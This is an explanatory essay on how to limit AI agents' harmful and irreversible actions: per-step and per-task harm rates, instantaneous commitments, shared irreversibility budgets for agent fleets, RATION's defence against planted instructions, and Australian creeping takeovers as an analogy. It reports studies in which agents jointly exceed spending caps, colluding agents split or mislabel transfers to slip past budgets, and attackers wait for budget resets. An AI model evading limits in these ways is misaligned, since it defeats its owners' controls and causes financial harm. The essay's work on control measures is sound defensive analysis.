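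The percentages are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use. AgentDojo plants attacks at a rate set by its design, both models are small and come from one family, and the 200 splits reuse the same runs. Nobody has independently checked the record of harms, in which a trivial harm counts as much as a ruinous one. A replay cannot show how an agent would respond to a warning, or whether the person who takes over would do better.

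### One disaster in a hundred steps

Suppose an agent's tasks each take 100 steps. In one task, the first 99 steps are harmless and the last deletes the customer's only copy of a database. Only 1% of the steps are harmful, but the task is ruined. If half of all tasks end this way and the other half have no harmful steps, the average share of harmful steps is 0.5%. That is within a 1% limit, even though half of the customers have lost their data.

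Yu and colleagues prove the general version as Proposition 1(i). For any budget α and any frequency of harm p between α and 1, there is a set of tasks in which the harmful-step share never exceeds α at any threshold, yet letting every action through ruins a fraction p of the tasks. The proof uses the same construction as the example: every task has at least 1/α steps, and a fraction p of the tasks end with their only harmful action. The proposition shows that disasters can be frequent even when the step share is low, but not how common such tasks are in practice.

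Longer tasks make a disastrous step harder to see in the rate. One such step is 5% of a 20-step task but 0.1% of a 1,000-step task. Anthropic found that its coding agent is working on its own for longer, so a mistake like the PocketOS deletion can be a smaller share of a session and be just as serious.

A harmful-step share is a rate per step, not per unit of time. At a share of 1%, an agent that takes 100 steps a day takes one harmful step a day on average, and one that takes 10,000 takes a hundred. Rates in different units can't be compared directly, and published evaluations are often unclear about which unit they use. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found 17 different units for an attempt, ranging from a tool call to a minute of clock time.

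Averages over time hide single events in much the same way. A step share divides the harm by a number that grows with every harmless step, and a daily average divides it by a number that grows with every quiet day. Dividing the token bucket's bound on spending by the number of days gives the highest possible average,

(b + rT)/T = r + b/T.

As T grows, the burst's contribution to the average shrinks toward zero. A burst of $1,000 adds only $2.74 a day to the average over a year, even if the agent spends all of it on one disastrous purchase in the first minute. The bucket still caps that purchase at $1,000, which a limit on the share of harmful steps would not do.

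Counting harmed tasks instead of harmful steps keeps harmless steps from diluting the rate. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts this way, marking a run as unsafe if at least one executed action breaks a safety criterion. A count over whole tasks can also include harm that no single step contains. *SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. A monitor that judges each step separately might approve both, so the task's share of harmful steps could be zero even though the two steps together leak data.

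Harm per task is still a rate. An agent that does 100 tasks a day within a 5% budget can cause harm in five of them every day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) makes the same point with a simulated customer-service agent. Human review reduced the chance of an irreversible catastrophe to about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, within a tolerance of 1 in 1,000. At a million sessions a year, that is about 660 catastrophes. The simulation's parameters are illustrative, but the multiplication applies to any per-task tolerance.

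### Commitments that leave no time to react

A per-task count also doesn't show when to step in. *StepSafe* (2026) criticises training data that labels runs only as safe or unsafe, because a monitor also needs to know the last step at which intervening would still prevent the harm. Once some actions begin, it may already be too late to prevent the harm.

Nagaraj, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Board, writing in a personal capacity, build a mathematical argument on this possibility. They consider an irreversible commitment that happens in an instant, such as a trade that executes or a wire transfer that goes out. Let Λ be its hazard, roughly the chance per day that it happens. Their Corollary 4.13 gives the chance of at least one such commitment within T days as

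1 − e^(−ΛT),

whatever the number of monitors, how often they look, or what they have the power to do. With Λ at 0.001 a day, the chance over a year is about 31%.

The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of the result. It assumes that the commitment is instantaneous, that its hazard is constant and depends only on which actions are available to the agent, and that no intervention while the agent is running changes the hazard or the agent's tendency to start misbehaving. The number of commitments in T days then follows a Poisson distribution with mean ΛT, so the chance of none is e^(−ΛT), regardless of what a monitor does.

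Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention helps, by which they mean restricting the agent's possible actions before it runs. For example, a trading firm can have the gateway to the exchange reject orders above a maximum size, because monitoring completed trades would catch an oversized order too late to prevent the trade.

They also count a mandatory delay or confirmation step as prevention. If a transfer becomes final some time after it starts, the commitment is no longer instantaneous, and the corollary does not apply. As with Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, somebody can cancel the transfer if detecting the problem and reacting to it take less time than the delay. A monitor may detect the problem, but it can succeed only because somebody redesigned the action beforehand to leave a gap. A gate that checks an action before it executes uses a similar gap, so the corollary is not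 an argument against gates like G-CARB's.

This classification makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition, since it counts a measure that gives people time to react as prevention. The claim about halting is also too strong. The assumptions imply that an owner who switched off the agent on the first morning would face the same chance of a bad transfer during the year as one who never did, even though an agent that is off sends no transfers.

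Nagaraj and Lee reply that a halt helps only if it comes before the commitment, and that the controller learns of the commitment only when it happens. That rules out a halt triggered by the commitment itself, but not one triggered earlier by a week of odd behaviour or by the owner ending the project. Their simulation can't settle whether such earlier halts would work, because it draws the times of the commitments independently of anything the monitors do. The argument does establish the narrower but still important point that monitoring cannot stop an instantaneous action when that action is the first sign of trouble.

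### Small chances over a long time

Nagaraj and Lee list rate-limiting among the measures a controller takes once it suspects misbehaviour, and they assume that it leaves the hazard unchanged. But a permanent cap on risky actions does change the hazard. If each risky action has a chance p of causing disaster and the agent takes a such actions per day, the daily hazard is about ap, so halving the number of actions roughly halves it.

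The chance still accumulates. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000 and the agent takes 100 risky actions a day. (If 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, it takes 12,500 actions a day altogether.) The chance of a disaster on any one day is about 0.1%. Over a year the agent takes 36,500 risky actions, and the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^36,500 ≈ 31%.

A cap of 50 a day lowers this to 17%, but the chance reaches 31% by the end of the second year. Under a token bucket that releases r actions a day with a burst of b, the exponent is at most b + rT, which is also the limit on spending. As long as p and r are above zero and the grant stays open, the chance approaches 100% over time.

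| Limit on risky actions | Chance of disaster in 1 year | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 31% | 84% | 97% |
| 50 a day | 17% | 60% | 84% |
| 10 a day | 3.6% | 17% | 31% |
| 1,000 in total | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The table assumes that the agent uses its full allowance and takes all 1,000 actions within the first year. An owner with many agents would reach that number sooner. Nagaraj and Lee use the same formula for an agent taking several steps. Doubling the steps at most doubles the chance, so they are mistaken when they describe the chance as growing faster than the number of steps.

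A total limit bounds the chance of disaster, though not its size. Bouke gives a formula for the largest number of attempts that keeps the chance within a chosen tolerance. When nothing else can end the run, it reduces to

ln(1 − tolerance)/ln(1 − p), rounded down.

With a tolerance of 1% and p at 1 in 100,000, the agent can take 1,005 risky actions, or about ten days' work at 100 a day. To stay within the same tolerance for a year, it would have to take fewer than three a day.

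Bouke's full model also allows a run to end well, because the agent finishes the task or stops safely. If each attempt has a chance e of disaster and a chance s of a good ending, the chance of disaster over an unlimited number of attempts is e/(e + s). With e at 1 in 100,000 and s at 1 in 100, this is about 1 in 1,000. That limit applies to a single task, though. An owner who starts a new task every day takes that chance each time, which brings the total back to 31% in a year.

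Instead of reducing the number of actions, an agent's owner can make each one safer. Bouke splits the chance of a harmful outcome into the chance that the agent attempts something outside its permitted scope and the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. Narrower permissions reduce the second factor, and so does a delay if somebody uses it to cancel bad actions. If the owner of the 100-action agent catches 95% of disastrous commands during a delay, the chance over a year falls from 31% to 1.8%. Over ten years it is still 17%, so the owner would have to catch more of these commands or end the grant sooner.

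These figures treat p as the same for every action, which may be badly wrong. Suppose one agent in a thousand has a fault that gives each of its risky actions a 1-in-100 chance of disaster, and the others never cause one. The average is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that a randomly chosen agent causes a disaster within a year is about 0.1%, because only the faulty agent can cause one. Treating p as constant therefore overstates the risk when stable differences between agents explain the average. It can understate the risk if tasks become harder or attackers learn what works. Bouke also warns that an agent may behave differently when it knows how many attempts remain, so results from one budget may not carry over to another.

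Such a small chance is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 100,000, an owner would need to observe about 300,000 independent risky actions without a disaster. If each of the 984 recorded runs for one Qwen model had contained ten risky actions, all harmless, they would have provided about a thirtieth of the actions needed.

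## Fifty purchasing agents, each within its limit

The calculations so far cover a single agent. If a company has fifty agents and each can spend b + rT, together they can spend fifty times as much. This hardly matters on most days, because few of the agents need their full allowance, but it becomes a problem when something causes all of them to need it at once.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a trading day at a company with fifty purchasing agents, one per product line. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000 and has its own rate limit. The company accepts at most $250,000 of exposure per trading day, where exposure means the part of each order's value that it cannot get back. Then a supplier's price alert reaches all fifty agents, and buying immediately makes sense for each of them.

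Each run of the simulation lasts 1,000 steps, or ticks. On an ordinary tick, each agent has a 1-in-2,000 chance of proposing an order. The chance rises to 1 in 20 for 50 ticks after the alert. Order sizes vary around a median of about $15,000, and the company recovers a random share of each order, 75% on average. The researchers ran the simulation 300 times.

Every order was within the individual limits, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. Average exposure was about $600,000, or 2.4 times the tolerance. A hand calculation gives a similar figure. The settings imply about 24 orders in ordinary trading and 125 during the alert, at an average of roughly $17,000 each, for a total of about $2.5 million. The company would fail to recover a quarter of that, or about $630,000. The ordinary orders alone would have left about $100,000 exposed.

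The overshoot depends on how strong the alert is. If the alert had made orders ten times as likely instead of a hundred times, the same calculation gives about $155,000, and the individual limits would have been enough. The paper's most striking figure, 48 times the tolerance with a thousand agents, also depends on the settings, because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the fleet and its exposure grew twentyfold. A company with a thousand purchasing agents would probably accept more exposure. The simulation shows that agents can together exceed their owner's tolerance while each stays within its limit, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

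Another test added a circuit breaker, which halts every agent once the observed loss reaches the tolerance. When losses were observed instantly, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. With a delay of 50 ticks, it ended at 2.2 times, hardly better than with no breaker, because the alert lasted only 50 ticks. The delayed version is more realistic, since a buyer rarely knows when placing an order how much of the money will come back.

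Real language models can fail in the same way, even without a shared alert. *EAIR* (2026), a study of multi-agent company systems, let each agent approve payments of up to $20 by itself, while company policy capped the total at $40 a quarter. Over five scripted contacts with a simulated customer, the agents broke the cap in 48 of 60 episodes (80%). In 47 of those, several agents made payments that were individually permitted but together exceeded the cap. The experimenters put the agents under mild or strong pressure to meet performance targets, so the 80% figure is not an estimate for ordinary offices. In about two-thirds of the 48 episodes, the agent that crossed the cap could already see the earlier total, but only one acknowledged the cap.

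An owner therefore shouldn't count on agents to watch a shared total, even one they can see. If each agent checks only its own spending, the agents can together exceed the total, however careful the checks are. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves this with a two-line example in which two agents each validly spend 6 from a budget of 10. The paper's two remedies are to divide the budget into fixed shares or to have a single ledger check the total before each payment. Fixed shares are simpler, but one agent can't use what another leaves unspent.

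### One balance for the whole fleet

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler choose the ledger. Their irreversibility budget is a running balance of residual loss, kept by software the agents cannot alter. The budget works in three steps.

The software first prices the proposed action by identifying its type and estimating the residual loss. Because that loss is uncertain, the software charges a cautious figure, the 95th percentile. In the simulation, this is 52% of an order's value, while the average loss is 25%.

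Next, before the order goes out, the software checks whether the charge fits within the remaining balance and, if so, reserves that amount. It checks and reserves in a single indivisible step, so two agents can't both claim the last few thousand dollars. It also checks the charge against any smaller budgets that the agent or its project has.

If the charge would exceed the limit, the software refuses the order or passes it to a person. The software keeps an approved order's reservation when the order completes and releases it if the order is cancelled.

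Suppose the agents have already ordered $400,000 of goods today. That reserves $208,000 of the $250,000 budget and leaves $42,000 when the alert arrives.

| Event | Charge at 52% | Result | Balance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A orders $50,000 of goods | $26,000 | Approved | $16,000 |
| Agent B orders $30,000 | $15,600 | Approved | $400 |
| Agent C orders $15,000 | $7,800 | Refused | $400 |
| Agent B cancels at no cost | −$15,600 | Released | $16,000 |
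| Agent C tries again | $7,800 | Approved | $8,200 |

The software refused agent C's order even though it was well within the agent's own $50,000 limit. Under fixed shares, each agent would have had $5,000 a day, too little for this fairly typical order.

A full budget covers about $481,000 of orders. The company loses a quarter of that on average, or $120,000, which is 48% of its tolerance. The simulated runs settled at that level, and none of the 300 exceeded the tolerance.

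The budget provides this safety by refusing orders. It let through all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders that the alert prompted, and afterwards little could go through until the budget refilled. The simulation doesn't count missed bargains as losses, although the company may want its agents to buy before a price rise. One remedy is to let a person approve further orders against a separate, recorded allowance. With up to 50 such approvals per window, activity after the alert recovered to 93%, but this added $75,000 of exposure.

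A shared budget also makes it pointless to split a large transaction into small ones. When colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces, the individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget let through $459,000, however small the pieces. If the software charged those transfers at 52% of their value, they would have used about 95% of the budget and left almost nothing for the honest agents. Capping each agent at 5% of the budget reduced the amount the colluding agents could move to $200,000.

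Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, describes a related system and tests it on refunds. The system blocked a $500 refund, but ten $50 coupons for the same customer each fell below a per-action cap and went through. Chen's correction instead bases the charge on the running total E, at 1.5 × (E − $50). The single refund and the ten coupons then each cost $675, which exceeds the test's $500 budget. Charging coupon by coupon would still have released seven coupons before the budget ran out, so the system prices the whole set before releasing any, which requires it to identify which coupons belong together.

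### When the price is wrong

These results depend on setting the prices correctly. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved the prices, the company exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget at the correct prices gave almost the same figure, 33%, because a budget goes twice as far at half price. When prices were four times too high, only 5% of the proposed value got through. The researchers recommend erring on the high side, because an owner quickly notices that work has stopped but gets no such warning when prices are too low.

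Agents can also misstate what they are doing. In one test, colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable ones, which carry a lower charge against the limit. They moved as much as $1 million, and 77% of runs exceeded the tolerance. In the proposed design, a registry, rather than the agent, labels each action by its tool and destination. Anything it can't identify gets the highest charge that might apply. Someone still has to write the registry, which is hard when the right charge depends on backup copies that the owner may not know about, as in the PocketOS deletion.

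The third failure is the hardest to fix, because it can occur even when every label is correct. The 52% charge is based on the assumption that good and bad outcomes largely cancel out across orders. If the event that triggers the buying also makes the orders harder to reverse, they go bad together. When the average recovery was set to fall from 75% to 25% during the alert, the company lost an average of 75% of an order's value, not 52%, and exceeded its tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed it within budget. A ledger filled entirely with such orders would record $250,000 for about $361,000 of losses.

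To work, a price increase has to come almost immediately after the software detects the problem. With a delay of five ticks, 39% of runs still went over budget, and a delay of ten ticks was no better than doing nothing. Speed matters because the agents propose about 2.5 orders per tick during the alert, which would reserve about $22,000. At that rate, even an untouched budget would be gone in about eleven ticks.

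Even when the charge is correct, a residual-loss budget stops a single catastrophic action only if the charge exceeds the current balance. Chen asked three language models to remove a database table that looked unused but was needed. The system charged roughly 6,400 units for deleting it. No run deleted the table with a budget of 500 units, but 12 of 15 runs did with a budget of 6,500.

### The budget that resets

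The results so far apply to a single window. The irreversibility budget refills after each window, so in the long run it is a rate limit on expected harm instead of the usual dollars or calls.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this with a campaign that paced itself over three windows. The budget reset at the start of each window and let through 72% of the campaign in total. The attacker only had to wait for the resets, without mislabeling an order or exploiting a bad price. An average of 24% went through per window, so at the same pace the rest would go through within two more windows.

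A budget that does not reset, the obvious fix, either blocked the company's ordinary work or made no difference. The paper tested it as a single ledger for all three windows, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, and describes the result as "an outage or a no-op". Its other figures suggest why. Routine orders typically use about 85% of a window's budget, so three windows of normal business need about 2.55 budgets, and a total of 1.5 would run out during the second window even without an attacker. If the ledger counted actual losses instead of cautious charges, three fully used windows would come to about 3 × 0.48 = 1.44 times the tolerance, and a limit of 1.5 would rarely refuse anything.

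A larger total doesn't help much either. A total of 2.55 budgets would just accommodate normal business, but the resets allow only 3 budgets, so it would remove no more than 15% of what the fleet could do. If the attacker spent first, honest orders would be the ones refused. Releasing the unneeded part of each charge once refunds arrive would make a total last longer, but routine orders in this simulation lose about $100,000 per window, so a total of $250,000 would last two and a half windows.

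The difficulty arises because ordinary use is close to the limit. Suppose routine orders needed only 10% of each window's budget, with the rest kept for occasional busy days. Three windows of normal business would then need 0.3 budgets. A total limit of 0.6 would allow twice that amount, and an attacker could take at most a fifth of what the resets allow. Total limits suit agents whose normal use is low compared with their bursts. If an agent runs near its rate limit every day, a total limit will mainly stop honest work once the total is spent.

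Whether a reset is reasonable also depends on what happens to the exposure overnight. If the company resells its surplus stock or hedges against price changes, the risk may be gone by morning, and a fresh budget is accurate. But residual loss is by definition what remains after every recovery, so resetting the ledger removes only the record of it. A fleet that uses its full budget every day stays within its daily tolerance but loses, on average, more than $1 million in nine days.

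### Do agents really act together?

The simulation assumes that one event can lead many agents to take the same action. To see whether real agents behave this way, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. They counted a tool call as an external effect if it paid, refunded, deleted, updated, sent or created something, and 22% of calls did.

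The τ-bench analysis covered the 165 tasks with at least three recorded attempts and treated the attempts at each task as a small fleet. Attempts at the same task agreed far more often than they would if effects were unrelated to tasks, by up to 198 standard deviations. The AgentDojo analysis grouped runs that had met the same planted instruction while working on different user tasks. Across 35 such instructions, each with at least 20 runs, the same external effect appeared in 84% of runs on average and never in fewer than 48%.

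The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because agents given the same request to return a purchase should act similarly, and a large number of standard deviations partly reflects a large sample. The AgentDojo result is closer to the situation that worries owners, because the users' tasks differed and the runs had the planted text in common. Even so, the 84% may include some effects the users had requested.

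The runs in both benchmarks were separate tests with no shared budget, and updating or creating a record is often easy to undo. The recordings also contain no information about recovery. They support the claim that agents will act together, which a shared ledger can handle. They don't support the more damaging possibility that the agents' losses will grow together, which the ledger handled badly. The researchers conclude that shared triggers are "the common case", but two benchmarks are not enough to establish that.

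Agents may also fail together because they run on the same model. Nagaraj and Lee put the correlation between such failures near one and say that a bank should add up its agents' risks with no allowance for diversification. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism, in which a vendor updates a model and changes the behaviour of every agent built on it, and therefore recommends an aggregate ceiling across agents. A correlation near one seems too high for some mistakes, though. In Chen's test with the larger budget, DeepSeek-V3.1 deleted the table in two out of five runs of the same task. An owner who doesn't know the correlation is still safer adding up the risks.

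### Refilling by permission, or with each new task

Two other designs from 2026 refill the budget differently. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, March 2026), a proposal for governing military AI agents, requires a commander's permission to replenish it. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026), by researchers at the AI company Perplexity and two universities, starts a new count with every task.

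| | Mohammadi and Bindschaedler | Sahoo | Du and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system counts | Estimated residual loss | A score from 0 to 1 for each action | Calls, tokens and amounts |
| Who shares the count | All of an owner's agents | Each agent, plus the whole formation | Nobody beyond the current task |
| At the limit | Refuses, or asks a person | Pauses for a person | Blocks, or asks the agent to reconsider |
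| Refill | Automatic, each window | When a commander allows it | Automatic, with each new task |

In Sahoo's scheme, a fully reversible action, such as reading a database, scores 0, and one that nobody can undo, such as transmitting permission to fire a weapon, scores 1. Each agent adds up its scores and must stop for human re-authorisation when the sum reaches its budget. In the worked scenario, eight surveillance drones have individual budgets of 5.0 and a collective budget of 25.0. The individual budgets add up to 40, so the collective limit can stop the formation while some drones still have budget left.

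Requiring the commander's permission to refill the budget helps against a patient agent, because the agent gains nothing by waiting. This works only if the commander checks what the agent has done before granting more. If the commander renews the budget out of habit, it becomes a rate limit again, and experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent did become more willing to approve actions automatically. Sahoo lists operators' workload among the proposal's limitations.

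A more basic weakness of the scoring is that no action can score above 1, so no single action can exceed a budget of 5.0, however terrible it is. If one of the drones had authority to transmit permission to fire, it could do so five times before it had to pause. Sahoo also requires agents to show their planned actions in advance, which lets the commander step in earlier. The drone scenario is an illustration, not an experiment, and Sahoo says the metrics still need calibrating against real agents. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler think simple addition suits a few closely supervised agents but not dense fleets, where transactions may be split, labels may be false and losses may be correlated.

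RATION protects a single agent against instructions planted in the material it reads. In one motivating example, a log entry repeatedly induces an agent to restart a service. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline. Before a task begins, a language model turns the limits in the user's request into rules, such as at most $200 per transfer or three emails in total. Ordinary software then checks every call against these rules and blocks any that would break one.

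Du and colleagues added the rules in stages, which shows how much the total limits contribute. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs with no defence and in 22.4% with the user's per-action rules. Adding the user's total limits reduced the rate to 9.1%, and adding a list of permitted tools reduced it to 5.9%.

In its last stage, RATION counts all tool calls, tool calls that change something or contact somebody, and tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and sets a threshold for each at the 95th percentile of past runs of similar tasks. These thresholds reduced the attack success rate on the AgentDyn benchmark to 1.4%, but the share of users' tasks completed under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%. In the telecoms part of another benchmark, DTap, the attack success rate stayed at 6.4%.

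Unlike the user's limits, these thresholds do not stop an agent for good. When a call would exceed one, RATION holds it and asks the agent to reconsider. The threshold then rises by half, and the agent may propose the call again. An agent with a threshold of 20 calls would next be paused at 30, 45 and about 68. If it insisted every time, it would be paused only ten times before reaching 1,000 calls. Reminding a misled agent of the user's request may be enough to make it drop the planted task, but the thresholds do not limit how many calls a persistent agent can make.

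The user's limits are firmer, but they also end with the task. A user who allows three emails per task and starts ten tasks has allowed thirty emails, and RATION has no rule for counting them together.

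## Company takeovers by small permitted purchases

Australian company law has had a rate limit on share purchases since 1980. An investor who already holds about a fifth of a listed company may add another 3 percentage points every six months without making an offer to the other shareholders, a practice Australians call creeping. The allowance has no cumulative cap, so an investor who keeps using it ends up controlling the company, which is a threshold harm to the other shareholders.

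### Why control is a threshold

Shareholders elect a company's directors, usually with one vote per share. If one investor goes from 5% to 10% of the shares, the others can still outvote that investor and have lost little. Once an investor has enough votes to win every election, that investor chooses the directors, and through them the company's strategy and dividends. The other shareholders also lose a chance to sell at a higher price. A bidder for a whole company usually pays more than the market price, and the difference is called a control premium. After one investor has taken control, no rival can offer the others that premium without the investor's agreement.

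The law therefore normally makes a buyer deal with all shareholders before taking control. Section 606 of the Corporations Act 2001, in the version on the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), bans purchases that take an investor above 20% of the votes, or that raise a holding already between 20% and 90%. The best-known exception in section 611 is a takeover bid, in which the bidder makes the same offer to all shareholders. Another is a purchase approved by a shareholders' vote in which neither the buyer nor the sellers may vote in favour. The Act's stated purposes include giving shareholders time and information to judge a proposal and an equal opportunity, as far as practicable, to share in its benefits.

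Control doesn't change hands at exactly 20%, though. The real threshold depends on how many other shareholders vote. da Silva Rosa, Kingsbury and Yermack (2015), in *Evaluating Creeping Acquisitions*, cite a survey of 100 widely held Australian companies in which, on average, the holders of only 44% of the shares voted in director elections. If that 44% includes the investor's own shares, just over 22% of the company is enough to win. If 44% of everybody else's shares vote, the investor needs a share x for which

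x > 0.44(1 − x),

or about 31%. A contested election probably brings out more voters, which would raise both figures.

### Three points every six months

The creeping exception, item 9 of section 611, applies if the investor has held at least 19% of the votes throughout the previous six months and the purchase leaves it no more than 3 percentage points above its level of six months earlier. *Exceptions to the 20% rule* (2026 edition), a guide by the law firm Allens, gives the same limit.

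This is a carefully drafted rate limit. Each purchase is compared with the investor's holding six months before, so an investor can't buy 3 points on the last day of one period and 3 more the next morning, as a spender can under an allowance that resets. Unused allowance lapses. The Act also counts the votes of an investor's associates as the investor's own, so buying through ten companies doesn't multiply the allowance by ten. However, the exception doesn't limit the total an investor can buy over time.

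Suppose an investor has held 20% for six months and then buys as fast as item 9 permits.

| Time since first purchase | Holding | What the investor can do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 23% | Win director elections if turnout is very low |
| 6 months | 26% | Block special resolutions, which need 75% of the votes |
| 18 months | 32% | Win director elections if 44% of the other shares vote |
| 4 years 6 months | 50% | Force a tie at full turnout |
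| 5 years | 53% | Win any director election |

The time-to-threshold formula, with a burst of 3 points and a refill of 6 points a year, gives the same four and a half years to reach 50%. The investor must then wait another six months to go past it. But the investor could gain practical control within 18 months, so a shareholder who treats 50% as the danger point may badly overestimate how much time is left.

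Most creeping investors buy more slowly than that and don't get as far. Da Silva Rosa and colleagues examined more than 50,000 shareholding notices and found 242 cases of creeping in progress between April 2003 and April 2013. The median investor added 3 percentage points in total, at about 1.5 points per six months. The largest increase was 19.8 points, over about three and a half years. Among 189 investors who had probably finished buying, the median final holding was about 28%.

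The legal maximum therefore did little to slow the typical buyer. The researchers suspect that some investors stay below it because buying as fast as the law allows could alert others and push up the price.

### Control at 22%

Kerry Stokes, the chairman of the television company Seven Network, took control of a newspaper publisher with a single purchase of 3% of its shares. At the start of 2008, Seven held 19.4% of the publisher, West Australian Newspapers (WAN). Stokes demanded that WAN's non-executive directors leave and that he and his colleague Peter Gammell join the board. In February, WAN's chairman, Peter Mansell, wrote to shareholders that Stokes wanted control without paying an appropriate premium. A columnist predicted that Stokes only had to "play the waiting game" (Australian Newspaper History Group newsletter, 2008).

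Stokes did not get the seats at first. On the morning of 24 July, Seven spent A$41 million on about 3% of WAN, according to Business News' *Stokes' increases stake in WAN* (2008). That raised its stake to 22.4%, and ShareCafe, an investment news site, noted that Seven could not buy more until January.

WAN enlarged its board from six to eight and gave Stokes and Gammell the new seats, according to the marketing news service WARC. Two seats were not a majority, but the chairman, the chief executive and a couple of other directors also left. InvestSMART's *An old rule creeps into the spotlight* (2012) describes the result as Stokes taking control, and concludes that even the threat of buying 3% every six months can change who runs a board.

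At the July price, the whole company was worth roughly A$1.4 billion, so the shares Seven did not already own would have cost about A$1.1 billion even without a premium. Seven spent less than 4% of that. It is hard to say how much the purchase itself contributed, since Stokes had also been attacking the board's performance for months. In *The battle for WA News in 2008*, Mayne (2015), who had himself stood for the WAN board, calls the outcome a disaster for the investors who remained. Newspapers did badly under many owners in those years, so the later losses don't show that a full bid would have produced a better-run company. But a bid would have given those investors a way out at a common price.

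James Packer's purchases of shares in the casino company Crown were larger but probably changed less. When Packer's media and gambling group split in 2007, his private company planned to keep 37% of each half, according to the Australian Financial Review's *Packer punts on PBL split* (2007). Da Silva Rosa and colleagues record that his stake rose from 37% in 2009 to 50% in 2012. Item 9 would have allowed him to pass 50% in two years. GGRAsia (2015), a casino news service, reported another full 3-point step in November 2015, from 50.01% to 53.01%.

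Packer probably had practical control of Crown at 37%, which is above both turnout estimates. If so, creeping protected his control from rivals rather than giving it to him. He gave up his majority in August 2016 by selling 4.8% of the company (GGRAsia, *Packer gives up control of Crown Resorts with share sale*, 2016). Control is reversible in that sense, but mostly at the holder's choice, because the other shareholders can't make a majority owner sell.

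### Slower rates, and no rate at all

Other jurisdictions have chosen different allowances. Hong Kong normally requires an offer at 30%, but lets holders between 30% and 50% add up to 2 points in any twelve months without one. In India, the *Report of the Takeover Regulations Advisory Committee* (2010), written for the securities regulator, SEBI, recommended allowing 5 points per financial year for holders above 25%. The United Kingdom once allowed 2 points a year above 30%, later reduced this to 1 point, and has allowed none since 1998.

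| Rules | Offer normally required at | Allowance | Shortest time to a majority from that level | Shortest time from 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 20% | 3 points in any six months | 5 years | 6 months |
| Hong Kong | 30% | 2 points in any twelve months | 10 years | 2 years |
| India, 2010 proposal | 25% | 5 points per financial year | About 4 years | 1 day |
| UK, just before the 1998 change | 30% | 1 point in any twelve months | 20 years | 5 years |
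| UK since then | 30% | None | Offer required | Offer required |

The Indian figures are short because the allowance resets on a fixed date. An investor with 45% could buy 5 points on the last day of the financial year and go past 50% the next morning.

A low limit on the rate of share purchases delays a takeover for long only if the investor starts far from the threshold. British regulators learned this from a failed bid for the machinery maker Molins. The Independent's *Panel looks at 'creeping acquisitions'* reports that the bidder, the US investment company Leucadia, was left with a 45.5% stake. At the 2 percentage points a year then allowed, it could have reached a majority in less than three years. Molins kept Leucadia off its board, and Leucadia eventually sold its shares after adding only 2.9 points.

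The UK's Takeover Panel, which writes and enforces the takeover code, abolished the remaining 1-point allowance in August 1998. The Independent's *Loophole closed* (1998) explains that the allowance had let large shareholders gain majority control without making an offer to everyone. In The Lawyer's *Emerson's Astec bid prompts plan to ban “creeping' takeovers*, a Panel source said the change came directly from complaints by minority investors in Astec, a power-supply company. The US company Emerson Electric had taken control of Astec by increasing its stake over several years. Astec was based in Hong Kong and the British code did not apply to it, so the case showed the risk of gradual takeovers in general rather than a failure of the 1-point limit.

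India's committee kept an allowance but added a separate rule, under which anyone who acquires control must make an offer, however few shares they hold. The committee gave priority to protecting public shareholders and wanted them to be able to sell on terms no worse than a large shareholder gets. Such a rule could have caught a change of control at 22%, as at WAN, if a regulator could prove that control had changed. The UK Takeover Panel prefers to avoid that burden. Its *Dealings in Derivatives and Options* (2005) proposed extending the 30% rule to derivatives, partly so that the Panel would not have to prove who actually controlled the underlying shares. A fixed percentage is easier to enforce, but it can miss a change of control that happens below it.

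Regulators also have reasons to let large shareholders buy more. In October 2008, as share prices collapsed, India's regulator raised the maximum shareholding that investors could reach through creeping purchases from 55% to 75%. According to *Creep Up To 75%* (2008), a bulletin from the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, this was partly to help controlling shareholders consolidate their holdings.

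### Who acts in the time gained?

Australian defenders of creeping have always argued that it happens openly and gives people time to respond. In the 1980 parliamentary debate, one member called the provision fair because it gave shareholders and the public an indication of what would happen. The corporate regulator, ASIC, argues that control should change slowly enough for those affected to make informed decisions. InvestSMART, however, says the allowance was a concession to businesses worried about the rest of the new takeover law.

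The slow pace is useful only because purchases are disclosed. Otherwise, it would make a buyer harder to detect. Anyone with at least 5% of an Australian listed company must notify the stock exchange within two business days of each change of 1 point or more. But a notice comes after the purchase, so it can only help people respond to the next one. Seven used six months' allowance in a morning, and that purchase, which preceded the board's surrender, was over before other shareholders knew about it. A notice also shows how much an investor holds, but not how much more the investor wants. Australia's Treasury has complained that this makes it difficult for a board to advise its shareholders. Da Silva Rosa and colleagues reply that the investor may not know either, especially in a falling market.

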